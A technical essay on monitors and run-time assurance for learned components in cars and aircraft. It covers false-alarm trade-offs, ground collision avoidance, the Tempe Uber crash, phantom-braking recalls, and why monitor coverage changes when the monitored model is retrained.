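Designers can make the switch wait until several checks in a row raise an alert. But successive camera frames show almost the same scene, so false alerts are not independent. If a shadow on the road causes one, the shadow is probably still there a tenth of a second later. Five false alerts in a row are therefore likely to occur more often than once in about nine million hours, the rate if they were independent.

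The table shows how many false alarms would get past a five-in-a-row rule if the overall rate stayed at 0.5 per cent but one false alert made another more likely at the next check.

| Chance that a false alert repeats at the next check | False alarms after five alerts in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | One in 9 million hours |
| 20% | One in 4 hours |
| 50% | 6 an hour |
| 90% | 12 an hour |

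At 90 per cent, the false alerts come in about 18 bursts an hour, and two-thirds of the bursts last at least five checks. To reduce false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, designers would have to wait for more than 90 alerts in a row, which takes about nine seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alerts last in ordinary operation, because they cannot work it out from the rate per check.

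Waiting also uses up distance, since five checks take about half a second and a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in that time. The wait is longer if the monitor sometimes misses a real hazard. If it detects the hazard on 90 per cent of checks, independently, the chance that the first five all raise an alert is 59 per cent, and the average wait is about seven checks. Requiring only four alerts out of five raises the chance of confirming the hazard within the first five checks to 92 per cent, but lets more false alarms through. In a safety proof, a confirmation delay adds to the trigger distance just as a longer gap between checks does.

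Engineers need to test each combination of threshold and delay in hazardous cases, to see whether the system still acts in time, and over long stretches of ordinary operation, to see how often it acts needlessly. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that there is no more than one needless intervention in 10,000 hours, they need about 30,000 hours of operation without any. They can replay the same recordings through every setting, which saves a lot of driving, but a recording cannot show how the driver or the traffic would have reacted to an intervention.

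Engineers also have to justify the setting for each operating condition. A delay that is acceptable on an empty motorway may be too long on a street where a child can step out between parked cars. Low sun may cause much longer bursts of false alerts than an overcast sky. Even four thresholds, three delays and six conditions make 72 combinations.

### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a terrain map. It intervenes at the last moment the recovery would still work. The software usually overrides a human pilot rather than a learned component, but ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example of run-time assurance.

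*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Under the first criterion, the software may manoeuvre the aircraft only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The order suits a collision-avoidance system because the software runs on every flight, and on most flights there is no impending crash to prevent, so an intervention could only do harm. Pilots may also turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

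The flight testers measured "available reaction time", which is how much later the recovery could have started with the aircraft still clearing the ground. The test plan began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduced this in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds. They used separate blocks of flights to look for nuisance activations, first in structured tests and later in freer flying.

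The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that, in the last test flight, the crew flew low over the desert to look for needless automatic recoveries, or "fly-ups", and saw none. By then, the programme had collected data from more than 1,600 automatic recoveries over 141 flight hours. Even with no needless recoveries, those hours would show only that the rate was below about one in 47 hours. However, needless recoveries are most likely in low flying, so an hour of it is stronger evidence than an hour of cruising. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the Air Force put the system into service in 2014 and 2015, and that by 2021 it had saved eleven pilots.

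A ground collision avoidance system can protect an aircraft in nearly all simulated hazards and still intervene often when tested on records of real flights. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test for NASA's software for a Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The software protected the aircraft in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated hazards. On position records from 3,377 hours of real flights, it would have intervened 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, with at least one intervention in 34 per cent of the flights.

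By the published counts, 4 per cent of flights had five or more interventions, and together they accounted for more than 40 per cent of all interventions. Many of these flights were for training, with the pilot circling the same runway and setting off the software at the same point each time. The exact intervention rate is uncertain because the team had to estimate the aircraft's bank angle, which was missing from the records, and some records contained wrong altitudes. A few interventions, during practice emergency landings, were warranted.

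NASA's software already had zones around runways in which it would not intervene. For one month's flights, these zones cut interventions from 3,482 to 1,819. Most of the remaining interventions occurred just outside a zone, so the team suggested suppressing interventions within a set distance of any airstrip. This would leave more of the approach unprotected, and engineers would have to retest hazards there. But if the zones stay as they are, an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft.

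The software also reduces false alarms without switching off protection. It keeps checking three escape routes (a climb to the left, straight ahead or to the right) and intervenes only when the last remaining route is about to become unavailable. This gives the pilot as much time as possible. In the simulations, most interventions still left a comfortable gap above the ground, which suggests that the software could intervene later. But many of the failures happened at very low speed in steep mountains, so engineers would need to check that intervening later did not cause more of them.

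### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change erased the record of her movement. The system did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

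Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they had added a delay called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed braking for one second. During the delay, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking away from the road.

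When that one second ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late for that. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact. As a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But at the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so even without the delay the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. The delay, the braking limits and the rule against braking merely to soften a collision all made needless hard braking rarer, but engineers could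 learn how they affected real emergencies only by testing them together on hazardous cases.

The Volvo also had built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its self-driving system was in control. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes this to possible interference between the Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that disabling these features removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

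The operator was in effect the recovery function during the suppressed second. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. They also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A design that relies on a person in this way needs evidence of how attentive people remain after hours of uneventful driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when that could only make a collision less severe. It also re-enabled the Volvo's own braking.

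### Harm from needless braking

Braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the first brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a 30 m gap to avoid a collision, so it hits the first. The recovery function therefore needs its own hazard analysis. This must cover braking that starts needlessly, is too strong, or continues after the danger has passed, and how the effects change with traffic and road surface.

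In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their collision avoidance systems could brake earlier than drivers expected, which increased the risk of being hit from behind. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, attributes the early braking to camera software "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a closely following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries.

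Hyundai's chronology also shows that changing a setting can take a lot of work. The company began investigating in January 2025 and first reproduced the fault that June. It then analysed data from customers' cars, ran track tests in November, tried prototype software in February 2026 and tested the improved version in South Korea that spring.

Heavy trucks have had similar problems. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks and 347 reports that may involve needless braking. Of those reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles an hour. A rival braking system on the same models had a much lower claim rate, so at least some of the false alarms were probably avoidable. But claims about needless braking do not show whether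 the rival system also missed more real hazards.

Manufacturers and drivers may disagree about whether an intervention was a false alarm. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers 475 reports about Honda cars, three of which alleged a crash. Honda said some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Dealers would struggle to reproduce a fault that appears once in thousands of miles, so stored data from the moment of braking are very important.

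The number of false alarms is a poor measure of the harm they do. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, into unexpected slowing while cruise control or a driver-assistance system was engaged. NHTSA counted reports from about 25,900 vehicles but identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and complaints to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. These were faults in the driving function rather than in emergency braking, and NHTSA says that closing the case does not rule out a defect. Even so, the contrast with Daimler's 24 crashes among 347 reports suggests that engineers should record how hard, how long and in what traffic the vehicle brakes, as well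 as how often.

### How much availability to give up

US regulators and carmakers disagree about where to set the balance. From September 2029, new light vehicles in the United States must meet eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In the tests, a car must avoid touching a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver, and at up to 100 km/h with some. With few exceptions, manufacturers may not give drivers an off switch.

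Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that Honda, Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch and others told the regulator that these requirements would cause more mistaken braking. The physics partly supports this. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² has to start braking 0.9 seconds before contact at 50 km/h, but 1.4 seconds before contact at 80 km/h. If the system also needs half a second to confirm the obstacle, the first alert at 80 km/h has to come 1.9 seconds before contact. The driver may then be about to steer around the obstacle, so the system has to act on weaker evidence. These figures do not show how many more false alarms there would be, and the difference between the two systems on Daimler's trucks suggests that design matters a great deal.

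The standard limits false activation. In its tests, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. One test object is a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. However, the tests take place on a dry track, with no fog, no bridges or signs overhead, and no driving towards a low sun. Many of the Tesla complaints described sunny roads with shadows. A car could therefore pass the tests and still often brake needlessly on ordinary roads.

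NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of the industry's petitions, clarifying the warning signals and correcting a pedestrian test, but kept the no-contact requirement. In March 2026, the US transport department said it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

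A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that an intervention would prevent if it is, and C the harm it would cause if it is not. Intervening reduces the expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If needless braking does one-twentieth as much harm as timely braking prevents, the system should brake whenever the danger is more than about 5 per cent likely to be real. Automatic braking could then be worthwhile overall even if most interventions were false alarms. On the F-16, a sudden pull-up can do much more harm than needless braking, so the software should require a higher probability of danger before it intervenes. Tests can help estimate p, H and C, but they cannot settle how to weigh a pedestrian's safety against that of the driver behind.

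### Graded responses

Designers can avoid some of this conflict by starting with a milder response than a full handover. A false warning does little harm, so the system can warn on weaker evidence. Partial braking needs stronger evidence, and full braking needs the strongest. The US standard requires a warning before automatic braking, except when adaptive cruise control is engaged. Cofer's taxiing aircraft, which could slow down as well as stop, worked on a similar principle.

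Gentle braking can also offset part of a confirmation delay. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² during the half second in which it waits for five alerts, and then brakes fully at 8 m/s². It stops in about 4 m less than if it had waited without braking, when the delay would have added 10 m. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 1.5 m/s. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows equally gently ends up a little over 2 m closer.

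With the monitor described earlier, a car that braked gently on every alert would brake up to 180 times an hour. Even a mild response therefore needs a low false-alarm rate. Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. Hook and colleagues cite research in which pilots soon ignored spoken ground warnings, or turned them off, because so many were false.

A system may also choose between different kinds of response. Hook and Skoog describe an aircraft with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. When several monitors trigger at once, the switch selects the response to the danger with the worst consequences. Each monitor is simpler to verify than one large monitor would be, but engineers also have to verify the ranking of dangers, for example to ensure that a false terrain alarm cannot steer the aircraft into another aircraft.

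Each stage or response adds its own threshold, delay and false-alarm rate, and engineers have to test the transitions between stages. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Daimler for the rules for starting and ending each stage, the minimum and maximum braking in each, and what a driver must do to override it. It also asked for any required false-alarm rate and for the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how many real hazards a system detects at each false-alarm rate as its threshold changes.

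## Why monitor and model cannot be tested apart

A vehicle with a monitor has an accident only if the learned component creates a hazard and the monitor or the recovery function fails to deal with it. Measuring the chances of these two events separately and multiplying them usually gives the wrong accident probability, though it would save a lot of testing. Retraining the learned component can make the error larger.

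### The case for separate tests

The three billion test hours for an airliner follow from a general rule. If a system completes n trials or hours without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To show directly that a car has at most one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ an hour), testers need about 30 million hours without an accident.

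Splitting the claim appears to require far less testing. Testers could show that the learned component creates no more than 10⁻³ hazards an hour, which takes about 3,000 hours without a hazard. They could then show that the monitor misses no more than one hazard in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 hazards without a miss. Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ gives the same 10⁻⁷. Each result has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product may be only 90 per cent. Extending the tests to 3,700 hours and 37,000 hazards would bring it back to 95 per cent.

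Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses this kind of argument for redundant sensing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ for dangerous sensing mistakes and calculates that testing each subsystem separately takes about 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹. Two subsystems that each fail about three times in 100,000 would fail together about once in a billion, if their failures were independent. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* claims that developers can validate each subsystem and its later versions with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

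In a presentation, Mobileye applies similar reasoning to a monitor, which it calls a guardian. The guardian checks the primary system's answer, such as where the lane is, and the car uses a fallback system if the guardian rejects it. If each of the three systems fails with probability ε, the combination fails only when two of them fail together, with a probability of about 3ε². For ε = 0.001, that is three in a million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

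Independent errors are hard to achieve with neural networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) reports experiments with networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. The researchers also retrained committees of up to five networks with an objective meant to make their errors more independent. The committees still fell far short of the performance that theory predicts for independent networks.

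A learned component that creates one hazard in 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce the 30,000 hazards, which is as long as the direct test. Testers therefore save time only by staging or simulating hazards, and the saving is real only if these hazards resemble those the component would create in service.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Let x be a situation the vehicle may meet, c(x) the chance that the learned component creates a hazard in that situation, and m(x) the chance that the monitor misses it. E means the average over all situations, weighted by how often they occur. The accident rate is then

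E[c × m] = E[c]E[m] + Cov(c, m).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the monitor tends to miss hazards in the same situations where the learned component tends to create them. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) derives the formula for any main program paired with a checker, but writes it in terms of coverage rather than misses.

Suppose a car spends a tenth of its time in heavy rain, which makes the tasks of both the learned component and the monitor harder.

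| Weather | Share of driving time | Hazards per 1,000 hours | Misses per 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Average over driving time | | 1 | 1 |

The averages meet both targets exactly, so multiplying them predicts one accident in ten million hours. The true number is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5.5 × 9.1 ≈ 5,

and nearly all five accidents happen in the rain.

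The covariance can also be negative. If a heat-sensing monitor works best on cold nights, when a camera network is weakest, the product overstates the probability that both fail. Popov and Strigini point out that, because the sign is not known in advance, the product without the covariance is not a safe upper limit.

The testers in the rain example went wrong by weighting the misses by driving time. More than half of the hazards occur in the rain, so weighting by hazards would have given a miss rate of five in 10,000 and the right number of accidents. Multiplication works if the miss rate comes from the hazards that this learned component creates, in their true proportions. But that miss rate describes the monitor and component together, so testers cannot assume it holds for the same monitor with another component.

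Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates sines, with a check that the result is never greater than 1. If a bug makes the program always return 1.2, the check catches every error, but if the bug makes it return 0.3 when the answer is 0.6, the check catches none. The check works as designed in both cases, but its coverage is 100 per cent for the first program and zero for the second.

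Engineers often estimate coverage by fault injection, in which they break the main program and count how many of the resulting errors the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic radiation. Testing with a stronger beam that has the same mix of particles produces the same kinds of fault more often, so the measured coverage should also hold in normal use. The measurement could still be misleading if faults arrived so fast that a new one struck before the system had recovered from the last.

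Design faults can be harder to simulate realistically than radiation damage, because the bugs engineers think to inject may have little in common with the bugs already in the program. The errors of a learned component are more like design faults, so a monitor that catches 99 per cent of staged hazards may catch a very different share of the real ones.

### A better driver in a more dangerous car

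Retraining a learned component changes which hazards it creates, so it can change a monitor's coverage even when the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of hazards involving slow traffic ahead and 80 per cent of those involving cars cutting in from the side. The table shows how many hazards of each type occur over the same distance before and after retraining.

| | Slow traffic ahead | Cars cutting in | All hazards | Accidents |
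|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| After | 10 | 25 | 35 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

Hazards fall by 65 per cent, but accidents rise from 17 to 21 because the monitor's coverage drops from 83 to 40 per cent. Testers who assumed that coverage was still 83 per cent would have predicted six accidents.

Accidents can rise in this way only if some type of hazard becomes more frequent. If retraining had left the number of cutting-in hazards at 10, the vehicle would have had nine accidents. Coverage would still have fallen, to 55 per cent, so a drop in coverage does not by itself show that the vehicle has become more dangerous.

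Each type has to be narrow enough that the monitor's miss rate within it stays the same. "Cars cutting in" might include both gradual and sudden moves, and retraining could replace failures on gradual moves with failures on sudden ones without changing the total. Popov and Strigini reach the same conclusion for software in general. The only changes certain to help are those that correct some failures without adding any.

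In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a simulated car. The controller was a neural network that learned to drive around a town by trial and error, and the team saved a copy at five stages of its training. The monitor was conventional software with a laser scanner (lidar). It compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object ahead, and braked if the car came too close to stop in time.

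The team tested all five versions on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. Normal traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The team first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or finished its route, and recorded the controller's actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, and counted a success if the car avoided the collision. They recorded any earlier alert as a false alarm but did not let it slow the car. Otherwise, a false alarm might have delayed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not have tested whether the monitor could handle it.

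The controller improved unevenly, and the two safest versions on their own were those from stages 2 and 5. The table compares them.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
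| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later controller crashed 26 per cent less often than the earlier one without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. The monitor always helped, but it helped the earlier controller more because it was good at preventing the kinds of crash the earlier controller caused. The 4 per cent rise in crashes in normal traffic could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 600 runs, but the car with the monitor became less safe at all four levels of traffic.

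Terrosi and colleagues also calculated what testers would have predicted by combining the later controller's own crash rate with the coverage measured on the earlier one. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the prediction was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 per cent below the measured rate of 0.174.

More training was not always harmful. With the monitor, the stage 5 controller was safer than the controllers from stages 1, 3 and 4 at every level of traffic. A team that compared each new version only with the previous one would have seen an improvement at stage 5, and could have missed that the stage 2 controller was even safer.

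False alarms also depended on the controller. Between stages 1 and 5, they doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of checks in both settings with extra vehicles. At ten checks a second, that is a rise from about 140 to about 290 false alarms an hour.

The study's crash rates are weak evidence about a car fit for the road, because even the best controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in normal traffic. The monitor could not cause crashes in the study, because it braked only in runs that were about to end in one. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that retraining could also increase crashes from needless braking, if the controller learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that made the monitor brake. They say a safety argument cannot assume that such reversals never happen, though they do not claim that reversals are common.

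Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature controller, but later work has found the necessary condition, a retrained component that fails less often overall but more often in some situations. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a camera-based runway controller that researchers retrained on its own known failures. The retrained controller failed far less often, but in morning light at one airport, the original did better in a region of states. Whether this matters depends on how well the monitor handles failures in that region.

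Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether developers could make matters worse by training the controller on the monitor's alerts. The two-hazard example suggests they could, because this training would mainly remove the hazards the monitor detects. If it eliminated all the slow-traffic hazards but none of those from cars cutting in, the monitor's coverage would fall to 20 per cent. The car would be safer, but the monitor would add much less protection than expected from its earlier test results.

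### Monitors that may be perfect

If a monitor never misses a hazard, m(x) is zero in every situation, so the covariance is zero too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that engineers can use this fact even if they have only a probability that the monitor is perfect.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main shutdown system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults. Its designers therefore had to show only that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it is plausible that its design has no faults.

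Let F be the rate at which the main component of a monitored system creates hazards, and let P be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would miss at least one hazard. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every hazard. The expected accident rate is then at most F × P.

Multiplying is valid here because m(x) no longer varies between situations. It is 0 if the monitor is perfect and, under the worst-case assumption, 1 if it is not. Rain may make the learned component more likely to fail, but it does not affect whether the monitor's code contains a bug.

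P also stays the same when engineers retrain the learned component. If F is 10⁻³ an hour and P is 10⁻⁴, the limit is 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour, and each new version needs only about 3,000 hours of testing without a hazard. The 30,000 hazards are no longer necessary. However, this P is the most optimistic value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

The limit of one accident in ten million hours is an average over two very different possibilities. Most likely the monitor is perfect and prevents all these accidents. But there is one chance in 10,000 that every vehicle in the fleet carries the same flawed monitor and has up to one accident per 1,000 hours until someone finds the fault. A regulator might reasonably object to treating this risk as a steady accident rate.

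The monitor must also be simple enough for engineers to verify completely, and a single miss in the final tests invalidates the claim. Most learned monitors could not qualify, and neither could the laser monitor in the driving study. At best, it failed to prevent about a quarter of the crashes, so P is 1 and it gets no credit under the argument.

Shared parts are another difficulty. If the learned component and the monitor use the same sensor, one fault can defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term M for the rate of accidents caused by shared parts:

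accident rate ≤ M + F × P.

To support a target of 10⁻⁷, M must be well below 10⁻⁷, which is hard to show for a sensor working in all weathers. False alarms need a similar calculation, with a separate probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect. A modest claim is enough if a false alarm only prompts the pilots to check something, but the claim must be much stronger if a false alarm triggers a dangerous action.

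A monitor can be coded perfectly and still check the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a series of stalls when their instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification did not allow for an aircraft in a stall.

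Monitoring a poorly chosen property can also lead designers to weaken the monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor tracked the level in those feed tanks, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

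How well a property matches the real danger varies with the situation. For example, "no object within braking distance" may match the danger well on an empty motorway but poorly at a junction where another car is about to pull out. Engineers therefore have to measure the match rather than treat it as simply perfect or imperfect, and their analysis must again include the covariance.

Proofs that treat the learned component as a black box, such as the one for the two drones, are the best reply to Terrosi and colleagues. Such a proof remains valid after retraining as long as its assumptions hold, so engineers can test the monitor and the component separately. They also don't need to know the hazard rate to show that the vehicle is safe, although a component that keeps triggering the monitor will be of little use.

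The tests then have to cover the assumptions. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions go out of date. In the simulation, a learned controller steered a vehicle past ten obstacles to a goal, and a shield changed any command that would leave the vehicle too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The braking distance equals the mass times the square of the approach speed, divided by twice the braking force. A vehicle that becomes 50 per cent heavier therefore needs 50 per cent more distance to stop, and a shield that uses the old mass will act too late. Outdated shields led to collisions in the simulation.

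Engineers can repair the shield by putting the new mass and braking force into its formula. The controller has no such formula. Stolz and colleagues propose retraining the controller if necessary and measuring how it behaves with the new shield, including how often it reaches the goal and how often the shield intervenes.

Broken assumptions can also bring back the covariance. Suppose the brakes are weaker on wet roads than the proof assumes. An old controller that slowed down in the rain might never have exposed the error. If a retrained controller drives faster in the rain, it will create most of its hazards on wet roads, where the wrapper is least able to handle them.

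### Testing again after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that, without a proof of this kind, engineers need to assess the whole system again each time the learned component changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A team that updates its model every month would have to repeat the test programme 12 times a year, so it would be under strong pressure to find a shorter one.

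Retesting a component and its wrapper together takes little work if the component only classifies recorded data. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues treat a classifier and its wrapper as a single component that can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. After retraining, engineers can run the same labelled images through the pair and count the three outcomes again, provided nobody has used those images for training. Retesting takes far more work when the component drives a vehicle, because each new decision changes what the sensors record next.

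Engineers can also tell which results still hold after an update. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording the component versions that each check covered and marking the check as stale when any of them changes. For instance, retraining the landing network would make its monitor's measured coverage and false-alarm rate stale, but not a proof about the monitor's code.

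For the stale checks, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing the updated component together with its monitor, any filter on its commands, and its fallback. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) says the joint checks should cover detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. It also warns against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interventions. If a new model triggers twice as many alarms as the old one, a higher threshold could restore the old alarm rate and hide that the model has become more dangerous.

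Accidents can increase only if some type of hazard becomes more frequent, so engineers can run the old and new versions of the model on the same scenarios, look for hazards that only the new one creates, and test the monitor on those. An overall improvement can easily hide such hazards. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends keeping a suite of regression tests, which check that each new version can still do what earlier ones could.

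This comparison is a good way to find harmful changes, but it cannot easily rule them out. If the monitor might miss all the new hazards, the accident rate could rise by as much as the rate of new hazards. To show that the increase is below 10⁻⁷ an hour, engineers would have to show that new hazards occur less than once in ten million hours, which takes the same 30 million hours as the direct test. If they can also show that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of the new hazards, they need three million hours.

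If a system already has a proof that depends on perception errors, engineers may be able to keep the proof and check only whether the errors still meet its assumptions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data to estimate a range for how often a network makes each kind of error. They then calculate the lowest probability of safe operation, 1 − β, across those ranges. When conditions change, they collect new data and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates are still within the ranges. Together, these give a two-part guarantee, such as 95 per cent confidence that the system is safe on at least 99 per cent of runs.

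Peper and colleagues applied this method to changes in the surroundings, and it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. Retraining a network also changes its error rates, so the same calculation might work after an update, but they did not try it. If the new errors fall outside the ranges, engineers have to widen the ranges and recalculate β.

Old test results may also still count as partial evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated without failure in winter and is about to operate in summer. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with a few beliefs that the assessors can defend and finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

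In the example, the assessors begin 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They want to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, their confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent, the same increase that about 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter results add less and less, because the assessors are never certain that the two seasons are comparable.

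Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. To apply the method to an update, assessors would need grounds for believing that the new version is no worse than the old one. Terrosi and colleagues' results show how easily assessors could get this wrong. Without a monitor, the stage 5 controller was clearly better than the stage 2 controller, and an assessor might therefore have been 90 per cent confident of an improvement. But the belief has to be about the vehicle and monitor together, and that combination had become less safe.

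*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also lets assessors combine road tests with verification results for a safety subsystem, such as a monitor. Strong prior evidence can considerably reduce the testing needed, but testing can be pointless if that evidence is weak. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if test results may depend on one another and assessors start with too little confidence, even a long run of successes will eventually lower their confidence. They also found that each failure greatly increases the testing required. The increase is smaller under the 3/n rule, where a single hazard raises the 3,000 hours to about 4,700.

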